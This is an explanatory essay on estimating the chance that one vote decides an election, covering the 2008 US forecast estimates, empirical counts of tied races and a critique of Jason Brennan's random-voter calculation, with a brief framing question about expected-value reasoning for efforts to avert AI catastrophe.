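# The Chance of Casting the Decisive Vote, and Whether It Is a Guide to Averting AI Catastrophe

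## What a decisive vote is and how its value is calculated

A decisive vote, or pivotal vote, is one that makes or breaks a tie, so that without it the election result would have been different or less certain. This almost never happens in a large election, but when it does, one person's choice affects everyone the winner governs. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) lists several reasons why political scientists and statisticians want to know the chance of casting such a vote: it bears on where candidates should spend their campaign money, whether an electoral system treats voters in different places fairly, and why people vote at all.

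Several authors argue that a tiny chance of a very large public benefit can be reason enough to vote. Some writers reason in the same way about the money and careers that people devote to preventing an AI catastrophe, in which AI systems cause human extinction or a comparably bad permanent loss. Whether the reasoning carries over to those efforts depends on how it works for votes.

### Breaking a tie and making one

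Suppose two candidates, A and B, are running in an election where the candidate with more votes wins and a coin toss settles a tie. If the number of other voters is even, they may split equally, and an extra vote for A then gives A a certain win instead of a coin toss. If the number of other voters is odd, an extra vote for A matters only when A is exactly one vote behind. It then creates a tie, which gives A a coin toss instead of certain defeat. The philosopher Zach Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, calls the vote decisive in both situations.

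The size of the effect depends on what the voter would otherwise have done.

| How the others vote | A's chance if the voter picks B | A's chance if the voter stays home | A's chance if the voter picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| A one vote behind | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| A one vote ahead | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A decisive vote for A is worth half an election compared with staying home, because it adds 50 percentage points to A's chance of winning. Compared with voting for B, a vote for A is worth a whole election when the other voters are evenly split. With an odd number of other voters, switching from B to A gains only half an election, but it does so both when A is one vote behind and when A is one vote ahead. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023) that this is about twice the chance of half the effect, so the expected impact is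 the same.

Published figures for the chance of a decisive vote can therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on how they define it, without any disagreement about the election. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi 2004) defines a voter's power as the probability that party A wins if the voter supports A, minus the probability that A wins if the voter supports B. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan 2007) instead compares voting with staying home, and its "probability of a decisive vote" is half the chance that a vote makes or breaks a tie. Barnett also compares voting with staying home, but he uses the full chance and halves the benefit. These last two methods give the same answer, but halving both the chance and the benefit, or neither, would make it wrong by a factor of two.

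All these definitions depend on what would have happened without the vote, and some philosophers think this is the wrong test of whether a voter helped bring about a victory. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (Brennan and Sayre-McCord 2014) illustrates an alternative from Richard Tuck with an election in which the winner gets 6,000 votes out of 9,999. The loser has 3,999, so 4,000 votes would have been enough to win, and each of the winner's supporters has a two-thirds chance of belonging to the 4,000 that secured the victory. Yet none of the 6,000 votes was decisive, because the winner would still have led by 2,000 without any one of them. Tuck's measure may be a good guide to who shares responsibility for the result, but it is less useful for working out whether voting will change anything, which is the question behind calculations of its benefits.

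### The chance of a tie

Suppose that 10,000 other people vote, and that A's count among them is equally likely to be any whole number from 4,700 to 5,300. Only one of these 601 numbers, 5,000, is a tie, so the chance of a tie is 1 in 601. If the number of other voters is a hundred times larger, at one million, and A's share is again equally likely to be anywhere from 47% to 53%, there are 60,001 possible counts and the chance falls to 1 in 60,001, roughly a hundredth of what it was.

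On a graph with A's possible counts along the bottom and the probability of each count up the side, the forecast for the smaller election is a flat block, 601 counts wide and 1/601 high. The chance of a tie is the height of the block at the middle. The same rule works for a forecast of any shape. In large elections it is easier to draw a smooth curve over A's share of the vote, with a total area of 1 beneath it. In 1998 Gelman and colleagues used this approximation:

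chance of a tie ≈ f(0.5) / n

Here f(0.5) is the height of the curve at the 50% mark and n is the number of other voters. In the small example the curve is flat across a width of 0.06, so its height is 1/0.06, or about 16.7. Dividing by 10,000 gives 1 in 600. (The exact count gives 601 because it includes both end points.)

Real forecasts look more like a bell curve than a flat distribution. Gelman and colleagues calculated the chance of a tie in the 1992 US presidential election as if the national popular vote had decided it. Their forecast was centred on 51.5% for the Democrats, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5.6 percentage points, and about 92 million people voted. The height of that curve at 50% is about 6.9, and dividing this by the number of voters gives a chance of an exact tie of about 1 in 13.3 million. The Electoral College requires a second step, because a tie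 within one state matters only if that state can change the national result. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, estimated that the average voter's chance of casting the decisive vote in 2008 was 1 in 60 million.

The chance of a tie depends on both the centre of the forecast and its spread. Suppose the forecast for A's share of the 10,000 votes is a bell curve centred on 51%. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 570. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it is about 1 in 2,500, because the same total probability covers many more results. More certainty about a close race therefore makes a tie more likely. If the forecast is centred on 55%, the narrower spread makes a tie less likely, with a chance of about 1 in 11,400 compared with 1 in 2,800 for the wider one.

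A single vote can still matter when a very close election ends in recounts and lawsuits rather than a coin toss. A reader commenting on *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Gelman, 2024) brought up the 2008 Minnesota Senate race as an example of such an election. Norm Coleman led by 215 votes after the first count, and Al Franken led by 225 after the recount. A recount mostly spreads the effect of a vote over more situations. For example, A's chance of winning might rise steadily from zero at 100 votes behind to certainty at 100 votes ahead, or half a percentage point per vote. With 10,000 other voters, A's lead among them is always an even number, so there are 100 leads (from 100 behind to 98 ahead) at which one more vote adds half a point. If these leads are equally likely, their combined effect is the same as that of a single tie in which one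 more vote adds fifty points. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) accordingly treats the chance of affecting a disputed election as very nearly equal to the chance of a tie.

### What kind of probability this is

The probability in these calculations is the degree of belief a voter can reasonably have, before the ballots are counted, that their vote will be decisive. After the count, the vote either was decisive or was not. Because the probability depends on what a voter can know in advance, Gelman and colleagues took it from election forecasts.

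Past election results can help estimate the chance of a decisive vote even where no vote has ever been decisive. Of the 20,597 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1992, 49 were decided by fewer than 100 votes and 585 by fewer than 1,000, or roughly half an election for each possible margin. Gelman and colleagues therefore put the chance of a decisive vote in a randomly chosen House race at about 0.5 in 20,597, or 1 in 41,000. The estimate should be higher for a race known to be close and lower for one known to be lopsided.

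Two reasonable people with different information can disagree widely about the chance that a vote will be decisive. Another reader of Gelman's 2024 post objected to talk of "the" probability, and imagined an intelligence analyst who discovers on the eve of an election that foreign agents control the voting machines. The analyst's estimate would drop from something like 1 in 10 million to zero. Gelman replied that the number always depends on a model and the data behind it. He gave the example of California, where some 15 to 20 million people vote in a presidential election, but the chance of a tie in the state is far below 1 in 20 million because nobody expects a close result there.

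### Chance times benefit, minus cost

The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. A ticket with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $500, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of 50 cents. Edlin and colleagues write the expected value of voting, compared with staying home, as

pB − c

where p is the probability that the vote is decisive, B is the benefit of having the preferred candidate win, and c is the cost of voting, less any direct satisfaction that the voter gets from taking part. Voting is worth it when pB is larger than c.

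In the election with 10,000 other voters, the chance of a tie is 1 in 601, and the chance that voting rather than staying home changes the result is half that, or 1 in 1,202. A voter who personally stands to gain $5,000 from A's victory can therefore expect about $4.16 from voting. If the trip takes $15 worth of time, the voter is better off at home by nearly $11. The expected personal gain is smaller in larger elections. In an example from Edlin and colleagues with a million voters, also with a forecast of 47% to 53%, a voter to whom the outcome is worth $10,000 can expect to gain less than 10 cents.

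Scholars trace the puzzle of why so many self-interested people vote to the economist Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). In his model, a citizen compares the benefits to expect from each party in office, votes for the better one, and abstains if there is no difference. But a citizen who reasons this way about parties should reason the same way about going to the polls, and for nearly everyone the trip is more trouble than the expected personal gain is worth. One possible answer is that B is too small because it leaves out other people. Downs himself did not equate a person's benefit with narrow selfishness, and allowed that charity could be a source of it. Edlin and colleagues go further and argue that, for a voter who cares about others, B grows with the population while p shrinks. People also vote out of duty or to express a view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's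 *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* (2016) explains, but a calculation of how a vote affects the result leaves out those reasons.

### From votes to AI catastrophe

Someone who gives money or a career to preventing an AI catastrophe can use the same formula. Here p is the amount by which the contribution lowers the chance of catastrophe, B is the value of averting it, and c is what the contributor gives up. B is so large that the contribution seems worthwhile even if p is minute. Many people distrust this reasoning, and the problem is usually illustrated with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an enormous payoff in return for the contents of someone's wallet. The promise is wildly improbable, but if the payoff is big enough, a person who goes by expected value seems obliged to hand over the money.

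Barnett cites the thought experiment as a reason to be uneasy about tiny probabilities in general, and admits that voting sometimes feels pointless to him too. But a voter's chance of being decisive comes from forecasts that anyone can check against past elections, and nothing comparable supports the stranger's promise. It is much less clear what supports the p in a calculation about AI catastrophe, and whether a contribution to averting one is more like the vote or the mugging.

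## The 2008 US presidential election: one chance in 60 million

Counting past ties does not give a useful estimate of a voter's chance of deciding a US presidential election. There have been too few elections, and the winner is the candidate with a majority of the 538 electoral votes, which nearly every state awards as a block to whoever wins its popular vote. About a week before the 2008 election between Barack Obama and John McCain, Gelman and colleagues instead calculated the chance from a state-by-state forecast dated 24 October. The forecast was by Nate Silver, one of the three authors, who ran the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight.

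### Ten thousand simulated elections

Early in a campaign, the state of the economy and past results are a better guide than polls. By late October polls usually come close to the final result, so Silver's forecast relied on them. The forecast missed by less than one percentage point in 22 states and by less than three in 39 of the 50.

The chance of a tie depends on a forecast's spread as well as its centre, so the forecast took the form of 10,000 computer simulations. Each gave Obama's lead or deficit in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. In one simulation, for example, Obama might lose Alabama by 20.8 percentage points, with 39.6% of the two-party vote to McCain's 60.4%. These percentages were converted into numbers of votes using each state's 2004 turnout, plus 4% for population growth and another 4% for greater interest in the election.

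The simulated results varied for two reasons. A national swing moved all the states together, as would happen if pollsters everywhere had overestimated Obama's support by two points, and each state also had fluctuations of its own. Without the national swing, the model would overstate the power of Utah's voters. Utah is so Republican that a tie there would almost certainly mean an Obama landslide elsewhere, in which case Obama would not need Utah. If the errors in different states were unrelated, a tie in Utah would not change the model's predictions for the rest of the country.

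### Is the state needed, and is it tied?

The first step for each state was to estimate the chance that its electoral votes would be needed. New Mexico had five, which left 533 elsewhere. If the other states split 268 to 265, whoever won New Mexico would become president. If they split 269 to 264, New Mexico could give the leader a victory or produce a 269–269 tie, and each such simulation counted as half. New Mexico's votes were needed in about 1.2% of the simulations, or roughly 120 of the 10,000.

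They then looked only at the simulations in which the state mattered and asked how likely a tie was there. With a hundred or so simulations and hundreds of thousands of voters, an exact tie would probably not appear even once. The authors therefore calculated the average of Obama's simulated leads in the state, M, and their standard deviation, S, and drew a smooth curve with that centre and spread. Its height at a lead of zero is

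0.375 / S × (1 + M² / 4S²)^(−2.5)

If the leads average zero and S is 30,000 votes, for example, the height is 0.375 divided by 30,000, or 1 in 80,000. The curve is a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, chosen to allow for unexpected shocks. It looks much like the bell curve (the normal distribution) but leaves more room for extreme results.

The paper calls this height the probability of an exact tie. Strictly, it is half that probability, because when the number of voters is fixed, a candidate's lead can only change in steps of two votes. The height is therefore the chance that voting, rather than staying home, changes the state's result, so the estimates can go into the formula pB − c without being halved again.

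Multiplying the two chances gives the chance that one vote decides the presidency.

| State | Chance its electoral votes are needed | Chance one vote decides the state, if so | Chance one vote decides the presidency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | 1.2% | 1 in 77,000 | about 1 in 6 million |
| New Hampshire | under 1% | 1 in 70,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| California | 18% | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 560 million |

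California's 55 electoral votes were far more likely to be needed than New Hampshire's handful, but its electorate was much larger and its result much less in doubt. A vote was most likely to be decisive in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, all small or medium-sized states near the national political centre. The paper rounds the chance in these four states to 1 in 10 million, although its more detailed numbers give a somewhat higher chance for New Mexico.

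The average chance across the country, weighted by turnout, was 1 in 60 million. About 131 million people voted, so this was a little over twice the 1/n baseline of 1 in 131 million. At that baseline, a vote's expected benefit to the public roughly equals the better result's benefit to one average person. A voter in one of the four most favourable states had about 13 times the baseline chance, and a voter in California had about a quarter of the baseline.

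The differences between states matter to anyone deciding where to campaign. By the paper's calculations, 1,000 additional supporters voting in New Mexico would have a 1 in 6,000 chance of swinging the presidency. Matching that chance would take 10,000 additional supporters picked at random from the whole country.

### How far to trust the figures for safe states

The lowest estimate was for the District of Columbia, at 1 in 500 billion. This number depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. With a normal distribution, it would have been 5 in 10⁸⁵. The same change would have cut Utah's estimate from 1 in 5 billion to about 1 in a million billion. In Ohio it would have raised the estimate only slightly, from 1 in 32 million to 1 in 29 million.

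The two curves are similar near the middle but differ in the tails. At a tie, the Student-t curve is only about 6% lower than the normal curve when the average lead is zero, but more than a billion billion times higher when the average lead is ten standard deviations from zero. It is impossible to tell from past elections which curve is right, because there have been far too few to measure how often a forecast misses by ten standard deviations.

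Forecasters have had trouble with the tails since then too. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) considers what it would mean if Donald Trump won New Jersey or California. In a model with independent state errors, such a win would be a fluke that revealed very little about the national swing. Forecasters normally check the correlations between states, but these come mostly from the ordinary simulations, so they may look sensible even when the states behave strangely in the extreme ones. The modellers behind a rival forecast for The Economist had similar doubts about their own work. *Concerns with our Economist election forecast* lists the tails of the national vote as its first concern, at a time when the model gave Joe Biden a better than 99% chance of winning the popular vote.

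It is therefore safe to conclude that a vote in the District of Columbia or Utah had far less than the 1/n chance of deciding the 2008 election, but the estimates can't reliably distinguish a chance of 1 in 50 billion from 1 in 500 billion. The national average is much more robust because nearly all of it comes from competitive states. California had about a tenth of the country's voters, and even if the true chance there were ten times the estimate, the national average would rise by only about a tenth.

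### Estimates from 1992 to 2024

The 2008 calculation built on Gelman and colleagues' study of the 1992 election, which did the multiplication in the opposite order. That study began with the chance of a tie in each state, then re-estimated the forecast as if the tie had happened, to see how often the state would decide the Electoral College. The forecast used information available about two months before the vote, such as economic growth, early polls and each state's past results. It allowed for a national error of about 2.5 percentage points, regional errors of 2.5 points (5 in the South) and state errors of 3.5 points.

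The same method gave a chance of about 1 in 10 million for six of the nine earlier elections that the study covered between 1952 and 1988. For the landslides of 1964, 1972 and 1984, the chance was on the order of 1 in hundreds of millions. The study treated the contrast between the landslides and the other six elections as reliable, but not the exact landslide figures, which again depended on the tails.

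They also checked the rough size of these chances without a forecast. In their data, 18% of state results fell between 48% and 52%, and in 2 of 11 presidential elections a switch of 50 electoral votes would have changed the winner. These frequencies give a voter in a state with 10 electoral votes and a turnout of 2 million a 1 in 25 million chance of being decisive. This figure is an average over close and lopsided elections, so it is reasonably consistent with 1 in 10 million for the close ones.

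For 2016, Pierre-Antoine Kremp applied the 2008 method to his own open-source forecast. For 2020, The Economist, working with Gelman and Merlin Heidemanns, simulated the election 20,000 times and published each state's chance of containing the decisive voter. Eric Neyman's rougher estimate for 2020 gave a voter in a swing state, one that either party might win, about a 1 in 10 million chance of casting the decisive vote. In *the value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, Neyman (2024) made a more careful estimate based on Silver's latest forecast.

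| Election | Chance that one vote decides the presidency |
|---|---|
| 1992 | about 1 in 10 million in most states; 1 in 3.5 million in Vermont |
| 2008 | about 1 in 10 million in the four most favourable states; 1 in 60 million on average |
| 2016 | 1 in 1 million in New Hampshire and Colorado; 1 in 2 million in Nevada, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania; around 1 in a billion in the safest states |
| 2020 | about 1 in 10 million in a swing state |
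| 2024 | 1 in 3 million in Pennsylvania; 1 in 6 million for a typical swing-state vote |

The figure for 2020 may be too low for the states most likely to decide the result. *The Risk of Narrow, Disputable Results in the U.S. Electoral College* (Geruso and Spears, 2020) used several election models, including two prominent forecasts for that year, and put the chance that 7,500 votes or fewer in a single state would decide the presidency at more than 1 in 40. If all leads from 7,500 votes behind to 7,500 ahead are about equally likely, a person who could wait and vote in whichever state turned out to be decisive would have a 1 in 600,000 chance of casting the decisive vote. A voter in a state with a 1 in 4 chance of being decisive would have about a 1 in 2.4 million chance.

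Neyman wrote his 2024 estimate partly to correct a much larger one, that each extra swing-state vote had a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the result. Some people were tempted to infer this because fewer than 100,000 votes had decided three of the previous six presidential elections. That figure was too high because nobody could be sure that the next election would be so close. Even if it was, nobody could know beforehand which states would decide it, and most extra votes would be cast in other states or add to a comfortable margin.

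A week before the election, Neyman repeated the calculation and got about 1 in 1 million for Pennsylvania. He still thought his earlier estimate of 1 in 3 million had been right when he made it, but since then the race had stayed close and Pennsylvania had remained the state most likely to decide it. A reader of Neyman's post independently reached almost the same answer. The reader expected about 3.45 million votes for Kamala Harris in the state and 3.48 million for Trump, with standard deviations of 80,000 and 90,000. This gave a 1 in 306,000 chance of a tie, which he multiplied by a 35% chance that Pennsylvania would be decisive to get 1 in 874,000. With 99% of the votes in, Harris had 3.40 million and Trump 3.53 million, both within one standard deviation of his forecast. This does not prove that his standard deviations were right, since wider ones would have been just as compatible with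 the result.

### A check against counted elections

Smaller elections allow a more direct test, because there are enough of them for some to end in a tie or a one-vote victory. *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (Mulligan and Hunter, 2001) covers 16,577 contested US House elections between 1898 and 1992 and 40,036 contested state legislative elections between 1968 and 1989. None of the House elections was tied, and only one had an official margin of one vote, a 1910 race in New York that the Democrat won by 20,685 to 20,684. Of the state legislative elections, which were much smaller, two were tied and seven had a one-vote margin.

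Mulligan and Hunter calculated that about one in 100,000 votes in the House elections, and one in 15,000 in the state elections, went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. The House figure is based on a single race, so it could easily have been zero or twice as large.

Counting near-ties makes the estimate steadier, as it did for the 1 in 41,000 figure for House races. Before an election with thousands of voters, a margin of one vote is about as likely as a margin of seven, so each near-tie can count as a fraction of a tie.

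Mulligan and Hunter used a slightly more careful version. They assumed that a tie is half as likely as any given small margin, because either candidate can win by that margin but a tie can happen in only one way. In the state legislative elections, 86 races had margins of one to nine votes, and another two were ties. Counting the ties twice gives 90 races spread over ten margins, or nine for each. The expected numbers are then 9 one-vote margins and 4.5 ties, a total of 13.5, or about 1 in 3,000 elections. The actual total was nine.

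Mulligan and Hunter also used a wider band of close races to estimate how the chance changes with the size of the electorate. In state legislative elections, the chance of a tie or a one-vote margin was roughly inversely proportional to the number of votes, and was about 1 in 6,000 in an election with 20,000 votes. The same pattern held in House elections with more than 30,000 or 40,000 votes, but in smaller House elections the chance unexpectedly rose with size. They suspected that close races had drawn more people to the polls, but did not test this.

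The largest of these elections had fewer than 2 million voters, so a presidential estimate needs evidence that the pattern continues in larger electorates. In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman and colleagues compared state legislative, congressional, presidential and European national elections, and found that percentage margins shrink only slightly as electorates grow. The chance of a decisive vote is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.9, where n is the number of voters. Over a thousandfold increase in n, this differs from 1/n by a factor of only two. In a random-voter model with evenly matched candidates, the chance falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n, because the model leaves out the local and national swings that move many voters at once.

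### Recounts and courts

In the counted elections, margins of less than five votes were rarer than expected. Among state legislative races, 29 had margins of one to four votes, 39 had margins of 11 to 14, and 46 had margins of 21 to 24. Mulligan and Hunter thought recounts might explain this, because officials recount very close results and correcting errors tends to widen the margin.

They searched old newspapers for reports on the ten races with official margins of zero or one vote. In five of them, a later count or a new election gave a different margin. The original count in a 1910 New York race contained an arithmetic error, and the later count gave the winner a lead of six votes. In a 1978 North Dakota race, a candidate who had won by one vote lost by six after another recount. Rhode Island settled a tie from the same year by holding the election again two months later.

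Counting only the other five as genuine would halve the frequency of ties and one-vote margins. This may be too large a correction, because Mulligan and Hunter did not check the remaining 56,603 elections, and a recount could have brought some of those closer to a tie. They concluded more broadly that, even after an election, nobody can be certain whether one vote decided it.

A common objection to all the estimates is that one vote could never decide the election, because a very close result would lead to recounts and lawsuits, and judges would then admit or throw out ballots in large blocks. A reader of the original announcement of the 2008 study by Gelman and colleagues made this argument. The 2000 presidential election was decided by 537 votes in Florida after such a dispute. Geruso and Spears note that officials and judges, rather than voters, may decide close elections, and that officials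 in swing states typically discard thousands of postal ballots.

But judges and officials intervene only when the count is close enough, and each vote affects how close it is. The earlier recount example treated both candidates alike. A vote's total effect is just as large if a court hears every close case and tends to favour B, so that A needs a lead of three to be safe. Suppose that A's lead over B, before A's last supporter votes, can be any whole number, and that each lead near zero has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

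| A's lead without the vote | A's chance, exact count | Gain from the vote | A's chance, disputed count | Gain from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 behind | 0% | 0 points | 0% | 5 points |
| 2 behind | 0% | 0 points | 5% | 5 points |
| 1 behind | 0% | 50 points | 10% | 15 points |
| Level | 50% | 50 points | 25% | 15 points |
| 1 ahead | 100% | 0 points | 40% | 40 points |
| 2 ahead | 100% | 0 points | 80% | 20 points |
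| 3 ahead | 100% | 0 points | 100% | 0 points |

Both columns of gains add up to 100 points. Since each lead has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring, the vote adds 1 in 10,000 to A's chance of winning in either case. The dispute spreads the vote's influence over six leads instead of two, and the court's bias shifts most of it to leads at which A is ahead. The total stays the same because A's chance must rise from 0% to 100% as the lead grows, whatever happens in between, and each step comes from one vote.

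An appendix to the 2004 paper by Gelman and colleagues proves the general case. Let W(v) be the chance that A ends up the winner when A's true share of the vote is v, after any errors, recounts and lawsuits. The chance that one vote changes the result is then

∫ [W(v + 1/n) − W(v)] f(v) dv ≈ f(0.5) / n

where f is the forecast curve. The part in square brackets is what one vote adds at each share. The authors assume that disputes arise only within a narrow range around 50%, say from 49.5% to 50.5%, and that nobody can forecast the result to much better than two percentage points. The forecast is then nearly flat across the disputed range, so its height there can stand outside the integral as f(0.5). What remains is the area gained by sliding the curve W sideways by one vote. W rises from 0 to 1, so the gain is a strip 1 unit high and 1/n wide, whatever the shape of the curve in between. (This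 is the gain from switching from B to A, so the gain over staying home is half as large.)

The proof would fail if W did not rise from 0 to 1, for example if hackers or corrupt officials chose the winner regardless of the ballots. A small risk of this makes little difference. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the votes will not count, a voter's chance of being decisive falls by a thousandth, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10.01 million. It would take a 50% risk to halve the estimate.

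## Jason Brennan's imagined election and the lower bound on a vote's chance

Based on forecasts, the average American voter in 2008 had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the presidency. In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan put a voter's chance of deciding an imaginary election of nearly the same size below 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹. If his method were right, voting to change the result would be pointless in almost every large election, however much was at stake.

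One candidate in Brennan's example is a financial wizard whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. There are 122,293,322 voters, as in the 2004 presidential election, and each has a 50.5% chance of backing her. Brennan calculated that a vote for her is worth $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. In a blog post, *Is There a Duty to Vote?* (2011), he raised the value of the better candidate's victory to $10 trillion, and a vote was still worth only $1.45 × 10⁻²⁶⁴⁷. For a vote to be worth one cent, the victory would have to be worth more than 10²⁶⁵⁷ dollars.

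### Voters as tosses of a coin

Jason Brennan took the method from *Democracy and Decision* (1993), by Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky. The method uses the random-voter model, also called the binomial model, which treats each vote as an independent toss of a coin with the same known bias.

Suppose there are four other voters, and each votes for A with probability p and for B with probability q = 1 − p. They can split two against two in six ways (AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BAAB, BABA and BBAA), and each way has a probability of p²q². The chance of a tie is therefore 6p²q², which is 37.5% if p is exactly 50%. If p is 50.5%, the chance is 37.49%, so A's small advantage barely changes the chance of a tie.

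With n other voters, the chance of a tie is the number of ways to split them equally, multiplied by (pq)^(n/2). *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) shows how to simplify this for a large, evenly divided electorate with a standard approximation. Allowing for a bias as well, the result is

chance of a tie ≈ √(2/πn) × (4pq)^(n/2)

The first factor is the chance of a tie with a fair coin, and the second is the reduction for the coin's bias. When p is 50.5%, 4pq is 0.9999. Four voters multiply the chance by 0.9999 only twice, but Brennan's electorate does so 61 million times, which brings the second factor down to about 2 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁶. The first factor is about 1 in 14,000. Together they give a chance of about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁶⁶⁰, and multiplying by $33 billion gives Brennan's answer. (Compared with staying home, a decisive vote is worth only half the $33 billion, but a factor of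 two hardly matters here.)

If p is exactly 50%, the second factor is 1 and the chance of a tie is 1 in 14,000. Barnett calculated that a vote would then be worth about $1.19 million, even after halving the benefit. A shift of half a percentage point in support therefore reduces the vote's value from over a million dollars to nothing. Even at 50.02%, the chance falls to 1 in 246 million, which is half the 1/n baseline.

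The psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose used the evenly divided version in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf made it well known in the 1960s as a measure of voting power. Its main result is that a vote's chance of being decisive is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters, so quadrupling the electorate only halves the chance. Some writers on voting power concluded from this that a state with four times the population of another should get only twice as many votes in a federal council. Since the chance in real elections is closer to proportional to 1/n, Gelman and colleagues concluded in their 2004 study that allocating votes in proportion to population is basically fair.

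### The fault in the model

The total of many independent coin tosses is very predictable. In Brennan's election, the standard deviation of the leader's vote is only about 5,500 votes, or 0.0045 percentage points. She expects to finish some 611,000 votes above the halfway mark, so a tie would be about 111 standard deviations below her expected total. Barnett calculates that her opponent's chance of winning or tying is less than 8.84 × 10⁻²⁶⁵³, which is about as unlikely as a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row. Even with only 500,000 voters, a candidate at 49.5% would win or tie less than once in a trillion elections, whereas real candidates who are a point behind in the polls win quite often.

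The mistake is to treat the leader's support as known exactly. A poll average of 50.5% is an estimate, and if the pollsters have reached too many of her supporters, it overstates her support across the whole electorate. Adding more voters averages out the randomness in individual votes, but it doesn't correct the polling error.

Suppose instead that the forecast is a bell curve centred on 50.5% with a standard deviation of two points. For a tie, the coin's true bias now has to be almost exactly 50%, and then the tosses have to split equally. The formula gives a chance of a tie for each possible bias, and these chances add up to the same total as a chance of 1 in 14,000 across a band 0.0113 percentage points wide and zero outside it. Under the forecast, the true bias has about a 1 in 456 chance of lying in that band. Multiplying the two chances gives about a 1 in 6.3 million chance of a tie.

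The rule from the first section gives the same answer more directly. Dividing the height of the forecast curve at 50%, about 19.3, by 122,293,322 gives a chance of 1 in 6.3 million. If we count half of the $33 billion, the vote is worth about $2,600.

| Other voters | Support known to be 50% | Support known to be 50.5% | Forecast of 50.5%, give or take two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 207 | 1 in 517 |
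| 1 million | 1 in 1,253 | 1 in 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 1 in 51,700 |
| 122,293,322 | 1 in 13,860 | 1 in 7 × 10²⁶⁵⁹ | 1 in 6.3 million |

Banzhaf's version of the model assumes that the true bias is certainly inside the narrow band, and Brennan's assumes that it is certainly outside. For someone who is unsure, moving the centre of the forecast from 50.5% to 50% raises the chance by only about 3%. The standard deviation matters somewhat more. With one point instead of two, the chance is 1 in 3.5 million, and with five points it is 1 in 15 million. Ord suggests allowing the leader's support to be anything from 40% to 60%. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance is about 1 in 24 million.

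This correction was not new when Brennan's book came out. *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) lists two earlier studies that treat the coin's bias as uncertain, by Howard Margolis (1977) and by Gary Chamberlain and Michael Rothschild (1981). Xia also proved that elections with three or more candidates behave similarly to the simple model. If the random variation in votes is independent, the chance of a tie is either zero, exponentially small in the number of voters, or proportional to a power of that number, as in Banzhaf's result.

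### A tied election in Victoria

Ord argues that events Brennan's model rules out for the lifetime of the universe have already happened. His example is the 1985 election for the upper house of the Australian state of Victoria, in which 2,461,708 people voted. In one province, Nunawading, the Labor and Liberal candidates tied with 54,821 votes each. The returning officer drew the Labor candidate's name from a ballot box, which gave Labor 23 of the 44 seats. One more Liberal vote in Nunawading would have left Labor with 22 seats and no majority.

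The tie was among the 109,642 people whose votes counted for one of the two candidates in Nunawading. If all of Victoria had voted as a single electorate, with one side known to have 50.5% support, the model would give a tie a chance of about 1 in 6 × 10⁵⁶, and searching the history of elections for a striking example could not explain a tie at those odds. In an electorate the size of Nunawading, the model gives a chance of about 1 in 100,000 if the leader's support is 50.5%, and less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ if it is 52%. How badly the model failed therefore depends on how close a race people expected in the province, and Ord gives no forecast. The counts of thousands of US elections in the previous section are better evidence than this tie, because nobody picked those elections for their results.

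Varty, the Liberal candidate, told the Victorian parliament later that year that a court had voided the tied election because of mistakes by electoral officers. She won the new election in August, and Labor lost its majority. In a similar case, the Liberals won the Canadian seat of Terrebonne by one vote in the 2025 federal election. Global News reported that an addressing error by the election agency had sent one opposition supporter's postal ballot back to her, and the Supreme Court annulled the result. The same Liberal candidate won the rematch with 48.4% to 46.8%, according to CFJC Today's *Liberals win Terrebonne rematch after previous one-vote victory overturned* (2026).

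### Brennan's reply

Brennan's figure reached a wider audience in 2012, when the journalist Katherine Mangu-Ward used it in an article urging almost everyone to stay home on election day. Gelman responded in the Washington Monthly that the calculation was innumerate and that any model producing such numbers must be bad.

Jason Brennan answered in *On the Probability of Being Decisive* (2012) that most published papers used some version of the random-voter model. In his view, Gelman held the minority position and had never explained where Geoffrey Brennan and Lomasky had gone wrong. He also thought it silly to reject a model just because it gave voters almost no chance of being decisive. He was right that a tiny probability doesn't by itself show that a model is wrong. But in 2004 Gelman and his colleagues had tested the evenly divided version against real elections and rejected it, and the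 model's predictions about upsets are easy to check.

Brennan also said that he had no stake in the dispute. His book argues that citizens have no duty to vote, but that those who do vote have a duty to vote well. The less a single vote matters, the easier the first claim is to defend and the harder the second, because a careless vote then does less harm. His case against a duty to vote does not depend on the figure, since the next chapter gives a separate argument that applies even if votes are valuable.

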